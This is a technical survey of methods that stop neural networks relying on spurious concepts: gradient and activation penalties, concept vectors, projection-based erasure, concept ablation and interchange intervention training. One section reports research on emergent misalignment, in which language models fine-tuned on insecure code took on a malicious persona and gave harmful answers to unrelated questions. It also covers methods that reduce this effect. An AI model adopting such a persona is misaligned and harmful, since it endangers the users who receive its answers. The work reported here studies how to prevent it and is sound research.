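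A third dataset shows how much marking the penalty needs. Its tiny images fitted two rules equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Networks always learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made them learn the other rule, but only with about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough when every training batch included marked images. Marking these images took no effort because the researchers knew where the corners were. On real X-rays, an expert would have to notice the shortcut and outline it.

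When nobody knows the shortcut, Ross and colleagues suggest training a network, marking the pixels where its gradients are largest, and training another network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels. Repeating this gives several accurate networks that use different rules, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second network reached normal accuracy, though some later ones relied on the squares again.

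### Deeper networks and cheaper masks

Training on a gradient penalty requires derivatives of derivatives, which are slow to compute. In deep networks, a marked region can also regain influence in later layers. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, therefore penalise activations instead. A convolutional layer keeps the spatial layout of the image, so a scaled-down mask picks out the matching part of each layer. Their penalty is

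(1/L) Σₗ ‖Mₗ ⊙ Aₗ‖₁,

where L is the number of penalised layers, Mₗ is the mask scaled to layer l, Aₗ is that layer's activations added up over its channels, and ‖Mₗ ⊙ Aₗ‖₁ is the total size of the activations under the mask. On VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, training ran at 12.1 steps per second without a penalty, 11.8 with this one and 2.6 with that of Ross and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues tested the activation penalty on 5,232 chest X-rays of children. They printed "ABC" on the healthy ones and "XYZ" on those with pneumonia, then swapped the tags at test time. With the penalty, all three architectures did about as well as networks trained on clean images. Ross and colleagues' penalty failed on the deepest network, DenseNet-121, which still relied on the tags. However, Zhang and colleagues chose λ using validation images with altered tags, which someone who hasn't found the shortcut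 can't make.

They also tried to avoid hand-drawn masks by training a "teacher" network on a small clean dataset, 1% of the size of the main one. The mask then covered the pixels the teacher did not rely on. This worked well on the chest X-rays. On knee X-rays, only one of the three architectures kept its accuracy, and it was still somewhat sensitive to the tags.

A related penalty applies to Grad-CAM maps, which use gradients to show which regions of an image raise the score of a class. *CAMAL* (2026) trains the network so that these maps match outlines of the object. It reduces the computation by adding up the correct-class scores of a batch and computing the gradient of the sum once, instead of running a separate backward pass for every image.

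### Penalising a direction in a layer

A mask can mark a place, but the brightness of an X-ray or the age of a face has no place of its own. A concept activation vector can represent such concepts. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, use one in a method called RR-ClArC, whose auxiliary loss is

(∇f(a) · h)².

Here a is the activation of a chosen layer, f is the output as a function of a, and h is the CAV of the unwanted concept. Kim and colleagues used the same slope to test trained networks, and RR-ClArC penalises its square during training. Annotators only have to label whether each image contains the concept. Dreyer and colleagues start from a trained network and freeze every layer up to the chosen one, because h would no longer represent the concept if those layers changed. They then train the later layers for ten epochs (passes through the data).

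Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, penalise an angle instead. They first fit a CAV, v, for the concept. They then compute g, the gradient of the task loss with respect to the activation, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The concept loss is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two:

L_C = |g · v| / (‖g‖ ‖v‖).

L_C is the absolute value of the cosine between the task loss's gradient and the concept's direction. When it is 1, moving along the concept's direction is the fastest way to change the task loss. When it is 0, a small move in that direction leaves the task loss unchanged. Without the absolute value, training could push the cosine to −1 and create the opposite bias. Replacing L_C with 1 − L_C trains the network to be more sensitive to an intended concept. Because the cosine ignores the gradient's length, this objective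 doesn't require deciding how large the gradient should be.

In the cow example, the gradient of the output with respect to (s, b) is (3, 0) for network A and (1, 2) for network B. For each network, the gradient of the task loss is a scalar multiple of the output gradient. The table also includes a network that uses only the background. Its "merged" direction, (1, 1)/√2, is the CAV an analyst would get from training images where s and b always agree.

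| Penalty | A: 3s | B: s + 2b | Background only: 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient along b | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Absolute cosine with b | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Squared gradient along the merged direction | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Absolute cosine with the merged direction | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

With the correct direction and λ = 0.1, B's total loss is 0.049 + 0.4 = 0.449, while A's stays at 0.049. Every network of the form w_s·s + w_b·b whose weights add up to 3 has the same task loss, so the penalty w_b² makes the total loss lowest at w_b = 0, which is network A. Training doesn't have to reach w_b = 0 for the network to classify a cow on sand correctly, because shape outweighs background once w_b drops below 1.5.

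The penalty can achieve this where reweighting the training images could not, because the direction of b carries information that the labels lack. The merged direction loses that information, and the squared penalty becomes (w_s + w_b)²/2, which depends only on the sum of the weights. That sum also determines the output on every training image, so the penalty makes the network less confident without shifting its reliance from background to shape. The cosine penalty with the merged direction gives network A and the background-only network the same score.

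### Finding the right direction

To get the direction of b alone, someone has to supply examples in which grass and cows vary separately, such as pictures of empty meadows. These can come from outside the task's data. Gupta and colleagues use sets of 50 to 150 images, for instance plain patches of colour for the concept "colour".

A biased network may still represent such images badly. In one of their datasets every zero was red, and the trained network's direction for "red" matched red zeros slightly better than red patches. They therefore take the direction from a teacher, DINO, a larger network trained on many unlabelled images, and train a small autoencoder to translate its activations into those of the network they want to correct. The teacher must represent the concept. When they used one trained only on grey digits, the corrected network classified 23.6% of coloured digits correctly,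 compared with 27.0% without a teacher.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found a different problem, in the way most researchers compute a CAV. The weights of a linear classifier point in the direction that best separates two sets of examples, which may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first of two activations and leaves the second alone, while unrelated noise pushes both up and down together. A classifier can cancel much of the noise by subtracting the second activation from the first. For noise along (sin τ, cos τ), plus independent noise of variance σ² in each activation, the best ratio of the second weight to the first is

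−sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ).

With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, this is about −0.83, so the classifier's weights point 40° away from the concept. These weights are good for detecting the concept but poor for penalising reliance on it, because a network with an output gradient of (0.83, 1) would incur no penalty even though its output would rise by 0.83 whenever the concept appeared.

Pahde and colleagues instead use a pattern-based CAV, cov(a, t)/var(t), where t is the concept label. With yes-or-no labels, this is the direction from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. In the example, this CAV is (1, 0) because the noise averages out. The method doesn't help when s and b always agree, because the averages then differ in both s and b.

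The choice of CAV made a large difference on photographs of skin lesions. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images, trained VGG-16, and tested it with timestamps on every image. Accuracy was 28% without correction, 36% after RR-ClArC with a CAV from a support vector machine (a common linear classifier), and 69% with a pattern-based CAV. On images without timestamps, accuracy fell only from 82% to 80%.

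The improvement was much smaller for a shortcut that was already in the data, the sticking plasters in some photographs. Accuracy on images with added plasters rose from 75% to 78% with the classifier's direction and to 79% with the pattern-based CAV. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based CAV lowered accuracy from 82% to 79%. Those networks had already depended less on plasters before the correction. The test images were also imperfect, because an automatic procedure cut the plasters out of some photographs and pasted them into others.

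### Results on planted and natural shortcuts

Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with the pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues on four tasks, each with a shortcut. They planted the shortcut in three of the tasks. The fourth used one already present in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which people with visible collars are rarely blond. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on images that contain the unwanted concept.

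| Task | Unwanted concept | No correction | Pixel penalty | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Extra brightness (planted) | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| Type of skin lesion | Message hidden in the pixel values (planted) | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Object in a photograph | Timestamp (planted) | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Hair colour | Collar (natural) | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

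Accuracy on images without the concept fell by less than two points in every case. The comparison with the pixel penalty is uneven for brightness and the hidden message, because both cover the whole image and so did the mask. The pixel penalty did nearly as well as RR-ClArC on the natural shortcut, which has a definite location. RR-ClArC added about 20% to training time, while the pixel penalty added 73%. On the hair-colour task, RR-ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on people with collars from 58.3% to 77.6% but lowered its clean test accuracy from 96.6% to 92.0%.

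RR-ClArC can also apply its penalty to a single class. The timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but digits are useful for recognising a digital clock. Dreyer and colleagues found that accuracy on clocks and similar classes dropped when they penalised every class, but not when they penalised only the tench score.

Gupta and colleagues tested their method, Concept Distillation, on digits whose colour indicated the label in training but was reversed in the test. The uncorrected network got 0.1% right, as did one trained with the pixel penalty, which could do little because the colour lies on the same pixels as the shape. Concept Distillation reached 41.8%, or 50.9% with an additional pixel-level loss. On the grey squares of Ross and colleagues, where location is enough to separate the misleading cue from the digit, the pixel penalty did slightly better (99.0% against 98.6%).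 On real faces, in a training set where the women were young and the men old, Concept Distillation raised accuracy for old women and young men from 56.9% to 63.0%.

Gupta and colleagues achieved part of the improvement on coloured digits by replacing the task loss in L_C with the average squared distance between an example's activation and the centres of its class's clusters in the same layer. This raised accuracy from 30.9% to 41.8%. As they write the formula, its gradient is twice the vector from the average of those centres to the example's activation. The penalty then discourages a class from spreading out along the unwanted direction, but it does not depend on later layers, so it could not distinguish network A from network B, which share a layer.

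The accuracy on recoloured digits is much better evidence that the penalty worked than the change in Kim and colleagues' score for colour. Gupta and colleagues report that this score fell from 0.52 to 0.21, and they read the fall as lower sensitivity. But the score depends only on the sign of the slope, and Dreyer and colleagues expect about 0.5 from a network that is insensitive to the concept. By that standard, the network that had classified digits by colour already looked insensitive, and the correction made it look more sensitive.

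### Concept-guided fine-tuning of vision transformers

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) applies this approach to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. The method needs no human annotation because a language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a second model, GroundedSAM, outlines them in the training images. The outlined regions together form a mask S, and everything outside it counts as non-concept.

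They then compute a relevance map by passing the score for the class backwards through the network, dividing it up at each layer, until every patch p has a relevance Φ_p between 0 and 1. Two losses compare this map with the mask:

L_concept = −average of log Φ_p over the patches inside S,

L_non-concept = −average of log(1 − Φ_p) over the patches outside S.

The first loss term rewards relevance on the concepts and has a weight of 0.5. The second penalises relevance elsewhere and has a weight of 1.2, because Elisha and colleagues regard reliance on the background as the main problem. If every patch inside the mask has a relevance of 0.8 and every patch outside has 0.3, the two terms are 0.223 and 0.357, and their weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.223 + 1.2 × 0.357 = 0.54. Lowering the relevance outside the mask to 0.1 reduces the sum to 0.24.

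A network trained on these two losses alone can produce relevance maps that match the masks while it gets worse at classifying. A third term, the consistency loss, prevents this. It is the usual classification loss, but with the network's current prediction as the target, so it strengthens existing predictions while the relevance maps change.

Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 1,500 images without planting a shortcut in them. The images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with three for each of 500 classes. They then tested the networks on images that differ from the training data: ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard models get wrong, ObjectNet varies backgrounds and viewpoints, and ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons. These are the results for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, with the full method and with each term removed.

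| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 33.8% |
| Full method | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| Without consistency loss | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Without non-concept loss | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% | 35.1% |
| Without concept loss | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% | 34.4% |

On ImageNet-A, penalising relevance outside the concepts produced most of the improvement, and rewarding relevance on them added nothing. The reward did help on ImageNet-R, where, as Elisha and colleagues point out, backgrounds are often simple. Across four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by an average of 8.0 points for classes left out of the fine-tuning and 7.3 points for those included, so what the networks learned was not limited to the 500 classes used in fine-tuning. The size of the effect is less certain, because the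 paper's figures for the full method with ViT-B on ImageNet-A range from 24.1% to 27.8%.

The named concepts contributed less than the method's name suggests. When Elisha and colleagues replaced the concept masks with outlines of the whole object, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell only from 26.1% to 24.1%. The training also merges all the concepts of a class into one region. It can steer a network towards a bird's beak but can't make the network use the beak's length instead of its colour.

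The automatic list also determines which parts of the background count as unwanted. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow context as a concept, such as water for a duck or a branch for a lorikeet. If a language model included "grass" in the list for a cow, the network would be trained to rely on that shortcut, so a person still has to check the list.

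## The case for removing the unwanted concept from the representation

A penalty can make the output insensitive to grass while leaving grass easy to decode from the layer, so a retrained answer head could start using it again. Supporters of removal want to delete the concept from the layer entirely, because the answer head can't use information that the layer no longer contains. In the cow example, deleting b changes network B's output from s + 2b to s, which is correct on every image.

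Removing the concept works only if it is absent in every form that the later layers could use, and a probe may miss some of these forms. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) state in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* that the probe must be able to learn every rule that the answer head can learn.

Removal is harder when the unwanted concept is correlated with the intended one. If most cows stand on grass, the shape of a cow also predicts grass, so a method that removes everything predictive of grass will damage the intended concept too. Much of the work on removal is about avoiding this.

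### A contest between an encoder and a probe

Ganin and colleagues wanted a network trained on one kind of image, such as computer-generated ones, to work on another, such as photographs. They attached a probe that predicts which of the two kinds an image is, and trained the layers below it, called the encoder, to make the probe's predictions fail. To remove a concept, designers instead train the probe on labels for that concept.

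The probe's weights change to lower its own error, L_probe. The encoder's weights θ change to lower the task loss and raise the probe's error:

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_probe/∂θ),

where μ is the step size. Ganin and colleagues implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the probe. It passes activations forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradients on their way back.

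Suppose one encoder weight controls how strongly the layer represents grass. Increasing it would lower both losses, with a slope of −0.2 for the task and −0.5 for the probe. Ordinary training on both losses adds the slopes to get −0.7, so the weight goes up. With reversal and λ = 1, the total is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the weight goes down. With λ = 0.2, the total is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the weight still goes up.

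In a small demonstration, Ganin and colleagues trained an adversarial network to separate two crescents of labelled points, and also gave it unlabelled points from the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. It classified all the rotated points correctly, while an ordinary network misclassified some of them.

This kind of training is often unstable, and a newly trained probe can sometimes still recover the concept afterwards. These problems led other researchers to look for ways to erase a concept directly.

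### Erasing a concept with a projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict the concept, then replaces every activation x with x − w(w · x)/‖w‖². This sets the activation's component along w to zero, so the classifier can no longer predict the concept. Other directions may still predict it, so INLP trains a new classifier on the modified activations and repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

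Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of their removal method to the vectors of words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she", reduced it only to 80.7%. A small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the method protects only against linear classifiers. That can be enough when only a linear answer head uses the layer.

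Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the remaining vectors less.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one projection can be enough. They prove that a constant guess can match or beat the expected loss of every linear classifier exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. This holds for all convex losses, including logistic loss. With a convex loss, a classifier's average loss over a group is at least the loss at its average score for that group. If all the groups have the same average activation, a linear classifier gives them the same average score, so guessing that score every time does at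 least as well.

LEACE makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where m is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and c is their covariance with the concept. The direction c is the same as the pattern-based CAV of Pahde and colleagues.

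To work through an example, suppose half the animals are cows, half the backgrounds are grass, and shape and background agree in 90% of images. Then s and b each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The unwanted concept is b, so c = (0.8, 1). This is also the second column of Σ, which means that Σ⁻¹c = (0, 1) and cᵀΣ⁻¹c = 1. The formula becomes

(s, b) − b · (0.8, 1) = (s − 0.8b, 0).

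| Image | Share of images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) |
| Cow on sand | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) |
| Other animal on grass | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) |
| Other animal on sand | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) |

The images on grass now average 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and the images on sand also average 0. Projecting at right angles to c would also make the averages equal but would move the activations further, by a mean squared distance of 1.78 instead of 1.64.

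The guarantee doesn't prevent a simple rule from predicting the background. A logistic probe trained on the new layer would learn nothing about the background, but the rule "grass if the first number is positive" is right for 90% of the images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that equal averages don't prevent a linear score from ranking one group above the other.

### When the two concepts go together

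The correlation between shape and background also causes damage in this example. LEACE subtracts part of the background from the shape signal, so grass now counts as evidence against a cow. Without noise, the sign of the first number still identifies every animal. But if the layer measures shape with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5, a classifier that uses this sign recognises only 66% of cows on grass, compared with nearly all cows on sand. Deleting b and leaving s unchanged would give 98% for both. If shape and background always agreed, s − b would be zero for every image, and LEACE would erase the shape signal along with the background.

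Holstege, Wouters and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks (*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, 2024). They used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds, and trained with 90% of the birds on the matching background. After LEACE, accuracy was 61% and 79% for the two common combinations of bird and background, and 91% and 95% for the two rare ones. In one example, a network corrected with INLP used the water behind a waterbird as evidence that it was a landbird.

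One remedy is to look for the unwanted concept within a single class. Among cows, s never changes, so a classifier that separates grass from sand has to use b. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* imposes its erasure condition separately within each group of task labels. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier on one randomly chosen class, though for a different reason. Linear classifiers may fail to predict gender across a whole dataset but still predict it within one profession, such as nursing. Working within classes requires the data to include at least a few cows that are not on grass.

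Even then, accuracy can fall sharply. Ravfogel and colleagues used the per-class version of INLP on a classifier that judged whether tweets were happy or sad, with the writer's dialect group as the unwanted concept. They varied how often each sentiment went with African American English. With no correlation, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, though the gap between the groups in the share of correctly recognised tweets shrank from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut itself, since the correlation helped the ordinary classifier.

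SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyses, keeps LEACE's guarantee but also preserves the covariance between the layer and the task label. In the two-number example, this only makes s − 0.8b larger. SPLINCE can't separate shape from background there, because the guarantee leaves only one direction.

### Finding both concepts at once

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), from Holstege and colleagues, does not provide LEACE's guarantee. It trains two linear classifiers together, one for the task concept and one for the unwanted concept, and forces their weight vectors to be at right angles. In the cow example the vectors can be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so JSE deletes b and keeps s. A probe can still predict grass from s, but only because cows tend to stand on grass.

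Real concepts may occupy several directions, so JSE repeats the search. It deletes a direction only if that direction predicts the unwanted concept better than chance and better than it predicts the task label. INLP lacks the second condition, and with more data it becomes more likely to find and delete the task concept.

Holstege and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair, and the unwanted concept is sex. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and some pairs have two exclamation marks added as a false cue. They fine-tuned an image network or the language model BERT, removed the unwanted concept from the network's last layer, and trained a new linear answer head. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the unwanted concept matched the label in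 90% of training examples and half of test examples. RLACE is a projection trained against a linear probe.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| Adversarial probe | 70.2% | 57.0% | not tested |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

JSE did much better than the other methods on images, and on Waterbirds the older methods did worse than removing nothing. When the training data had no correlation, all the methods scored between 87% and 88% on Waterbirds, so the older methods' poor results came from the correlation, not from removing a direction in itself.

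LEACE did best on the text data. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT had made the two concepts overlap, which would break JSE's assumption that they lie at right angles. In simulations with the concepts 75 degrees apart, JSE removed a little of the task concept and left a little of the unwanted one, but still did better than the alternatives.

In a separate test that measured the damage more directly, Holstege and colleagues trained BERT only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks, so training did not teach it to use them, and then applied each removal method. Only JSE left BERT's accuracy unchanged. The other methods reduced it more when the cue and the label were more strongly correlated in the data used to fit the methods.

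### Penalising the length of the concept vector

The projection methods edit a layer after training. Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Concept Removal*, build removal into the training objective, and apply it to several layers at once. At each layer they fit a linear probe whose weight vector is a CAV:

v* = the v that minimises (probe loss + (λ/2)‖v‖²).

The auxiliary loss is ‖v*‖², the squared length of this vector. If the layer has no linear information about the concept, the best v is zero. Since v* depends on the activations, changing the network's weights changes the length of v*. Klochkov and colleagues compute the gradient by differentiating the condition that v* satisfies at the minimum. Using the probe's loss as the auxiliary loss instead would give ordinary adversarial training.

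The network can shorten v* by scaling up its activations, without removing the unwanted concept. If it multiplies them all by ten, a vector a tenth as long makes the same predictions, and the penalty falls about a hundredfold. Klochkov and colleagues prevent this with batch normalisation, which fixes the scale of the activations.

The probe learns from a separate concept dataset, so the training images need no concept labels. Designers can also choose examples for that dataset in which the concept varies independently of the task.

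Klochkov and colleagues tested which layers to penalise, using handwritten digits with stripes behind them. The angle of the stripes revealed the digit in training, and the test images had no stripes. When only the second-to-last layer was penalised, two networks reached up to 98% accuracy, but a third, whose middle layers were much wider than its later ones, reached 84%. Penalising its widest layer as well raised the third network's accuracy to about 98%. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that narrowing a representation mixes the concept with useful features, so it is better to remove the concept before that happens. Using striped and plain letters instead of digits as the concept dataset lowered accuracy by only about 3 points.

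The results on standard datasets were mixed:

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Striped digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 0.2% | 93.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 86.0% | 71.5% | 91.1% |
| Deep Concept Removal | 83.9% | 68.2% | 57.4% | 96.5% |

Just Train Twice needs no concept dataset. It trains a network, gives more weight to the examples the network got wrong, and trains again. Deep Concept Removal outperformed Just Train Twice on CelebA and striped digits, but on Waterbirds it scored 17 points lower than ordinary training. The concept images for Waterbirds came from a set in which bird and background were uncorrelated, so better examples don't fully solve the problem. Klochkov and colleagues think that simple features such as backgrounds and colours are too deeply embedded in the representation to remove cleanly.

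### Removing a direction while a language model learns

Fine-tuning can teach a language model unintended behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when the training data presented the same code as educational examples. This suggests that the model had learned a malicious persona that was correlated with the code in training.

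Belrose and colleagues proposed applying erasure during training, though they warned that a network might respond by encoding the concept nonlinearly. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced a similar method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). They look for directions associated with the unwanted behaviour, either in the main differences between activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, or with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They inspect these directions and choose the unwanted ones. Then they fine-tune again, replacing each activation h at certain layers with h − (h · d)d, which removes the component along a chosen direction d of length one. Changing that component at those layers can't lower the training loss, so the model has to learn the task in another way.

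Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on emergent misalignment and on two multiple-choice tasks with misleading cues. For the insecure-code test on a 32-billion-parameter model, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.5% with the first way of finding directions and to 2.4% with the second. The models also learned less of the task, writing insecure code in 84.8% and 87.3% of cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.9% before any fine-tuning.

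Preventative steering does the opposite, adding the unwanted concept to the activations during fine-tuning and no longer adding it afterwards. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators compute the direction to add for a trait, such as malice, from the difference in average activations between answers that show it and answers that don't. Suppose the model fits the training text best when the malice component is 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce that value. If steering already supplies it, changing the weights would do little to improve the fit, so they change little and the component returns to about zero when the steering stops.

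Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls where a model learns a concept. When a training example contains the concept, a mask limits the gradient updates to a chosen set of parameters, which designers can later delete. In one experiment, the researchers routed the gradients from stories about forests and trees to added neurons in a small language model and then removed the neurons. The method doesn't require finding a direction, but someone has to label at least some of the examples, and a concept that appears in nearly every example of the task is hard to separate from the task.

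### Removing a correlation without labels

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that deleting a direction goes too far, because the direction may be useful to the model. Their method, GRASP, finds the direction without labels and only stops fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more.

GRASP begins with ordinary fine-tuning by LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weight matrices fixed and learns a small update to each. For each update ΔW, GRASP computes the strongest pair of directions, u and v, where v describes what the update reads from its input and u what it writes to its output. (These are the top singular vectors of ΔW.) It then discards the update and fine-tunes again, changing every gradient g to

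g − (uᵀgv) · uvᵀ.

If g has rows (4, 1) and (2, 3), and both u and v are (1, 0), this changes only the 4 to zero. Training can still change how the first output depends on the second input, and any connection between the first input and the first output in the original weights stays the same. CAFT would set the whole first output to zero, including the part that comes from the original weights.

The strongest pair matches the unwanted concept only under certain assumptions. The concept must push the weights in nearly the same direction in every example, the task must spread its influence over many directions, and the concept's push must be much stronger than the task's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the match between the directions, where 1 is perfect, is at least

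1 − 2T/(S√r),

plus an error that shrinks with more data. Here S is the strength of the concept's push, T is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If S is ten times T and r is 25, the match is at least 0.96. If S equals T and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a safeguard, since the theorem does not apply when its assumptions fail. But every update has a strongest pair of directions, and GRASP will block that pair even if it belongs to the task. The researchers recommend inspecting the directions before blocking them, so the method still needs human judgement.

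On insecure code, they compared GRASP with the same gradient projection using a direction derived from labelled answers.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction, most of the misalignment returned in the second epoch. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model finding other directions for the persona. There was no such return with GRASP, even after three epochs.

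The advantage was less clear in a second test, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. A version of CAFT that used GRASP's output directions reduced them only to 1.3%, but the resulting model followed the intended style of medical answer more closely, scoring 2.85 out of 5 against 2.28 with GRASP. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the difference between 1.3% and 0.5% is about six answers.

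The third test trained a model of the same size to give financial advice, using real Reddit posts, most of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 0.397 with GRASP, which cut the increase by more than half. Both kinds of training made the financial advice worse. Its substance scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.99 with GRASP.

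## The case for training on interventions

Bottlenecks influence a network's reliance on a concept indirectly, through the route to the answer. Penalties do so through the slope of the output, and erasure through the contents of a layer. Because reliance depends on how the output responds when the concept changes, some researchers prefer to include such changes in the loss. During training, they replace part of a layer with the value it takes on another input, work out what the answer should now be, and penalise the network for giving a different one.

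In the cow example, replacing a cow's s with another animal's changes the correct answer to "not a cow". Network A then outputs −3 and network B outputs 1, so the logistic loss is 0.049 for A and 1.31 for B. The two networks have the same loss on the training images, which lack this combination of shape and background.

### Interchange intervention training

Geiger and colleagues, who first posted the method in 2021, call it interchange intervention training. The designers write a small causal model, a program that computes the right answer through named intermediate variables. They assign each variable V to a set of activations in the network. For a base input b and a source input s, the loss is

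Loss(C(b, V from s), N(b, activations for V from s)),

added up over pairs of inputs. C is the answer of the causal model when V takes its value from s, and N is the answer of the network when the matching activations do.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the swap with a network that adds three numbers. The causal model first computes x + y and then adds z. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's first sum with the source's gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

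Suppose the network has two hidden units, h₁ = x + αy and h₂ = (1 − α)y + z, and outputs h₁ + h₂. The output is x + y + z for any α, so the task loss cannot determine α. The designers want h₁ to hold the first sum, x + y, which requires α = 1. When they swap in the value of h₁ from the source, the target output is 12, and the network outputs 9 if α = 0, 10.5 if α = 0.5, and 12 if α = 1. The squared errors are 9, 2.25 and 0. In general, the squared error is (1 − α)²(y′ − y)², where y′ is the source's second number, so training on swaps moves α towards 1. Each swap requires two runs of the network, and the layers below the swap receive a gradient from both.

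If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model correctly predicts the result of every such swap and is therefore a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers also test for this relation in networks trained in the ordinary way. In practice the loss rarely reaches zero, and Geiger and colleagues report the share of swaps after which the network gives the right answer.

A network can fail this test even if it is right on every input. Geiger and colleagues describe one with two hidden units that should output "true" only when both its inputs are true. It gets all four inputs right but fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps. In one of them, the first unit takes the value 0.45 from the input (true, false), while the second keeps the value 0.5 from (false, true). Adding the bias of −1 gives −0.05, so the network outputs "false", but the causal model outputs "true" because both its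 values are now true. A single training step on a swap raised the share of correct swaps from 81.25% to 100%.

### What the swaps taught the networks

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Digits 0 to 3 select the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training grids never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the other two positions had similar gaps. They divided an early layer of an image network into quadrants and swapped one quadrant at a time. They also swapped between positions, for example by moving the activations for a bottom-left digit to the top right.

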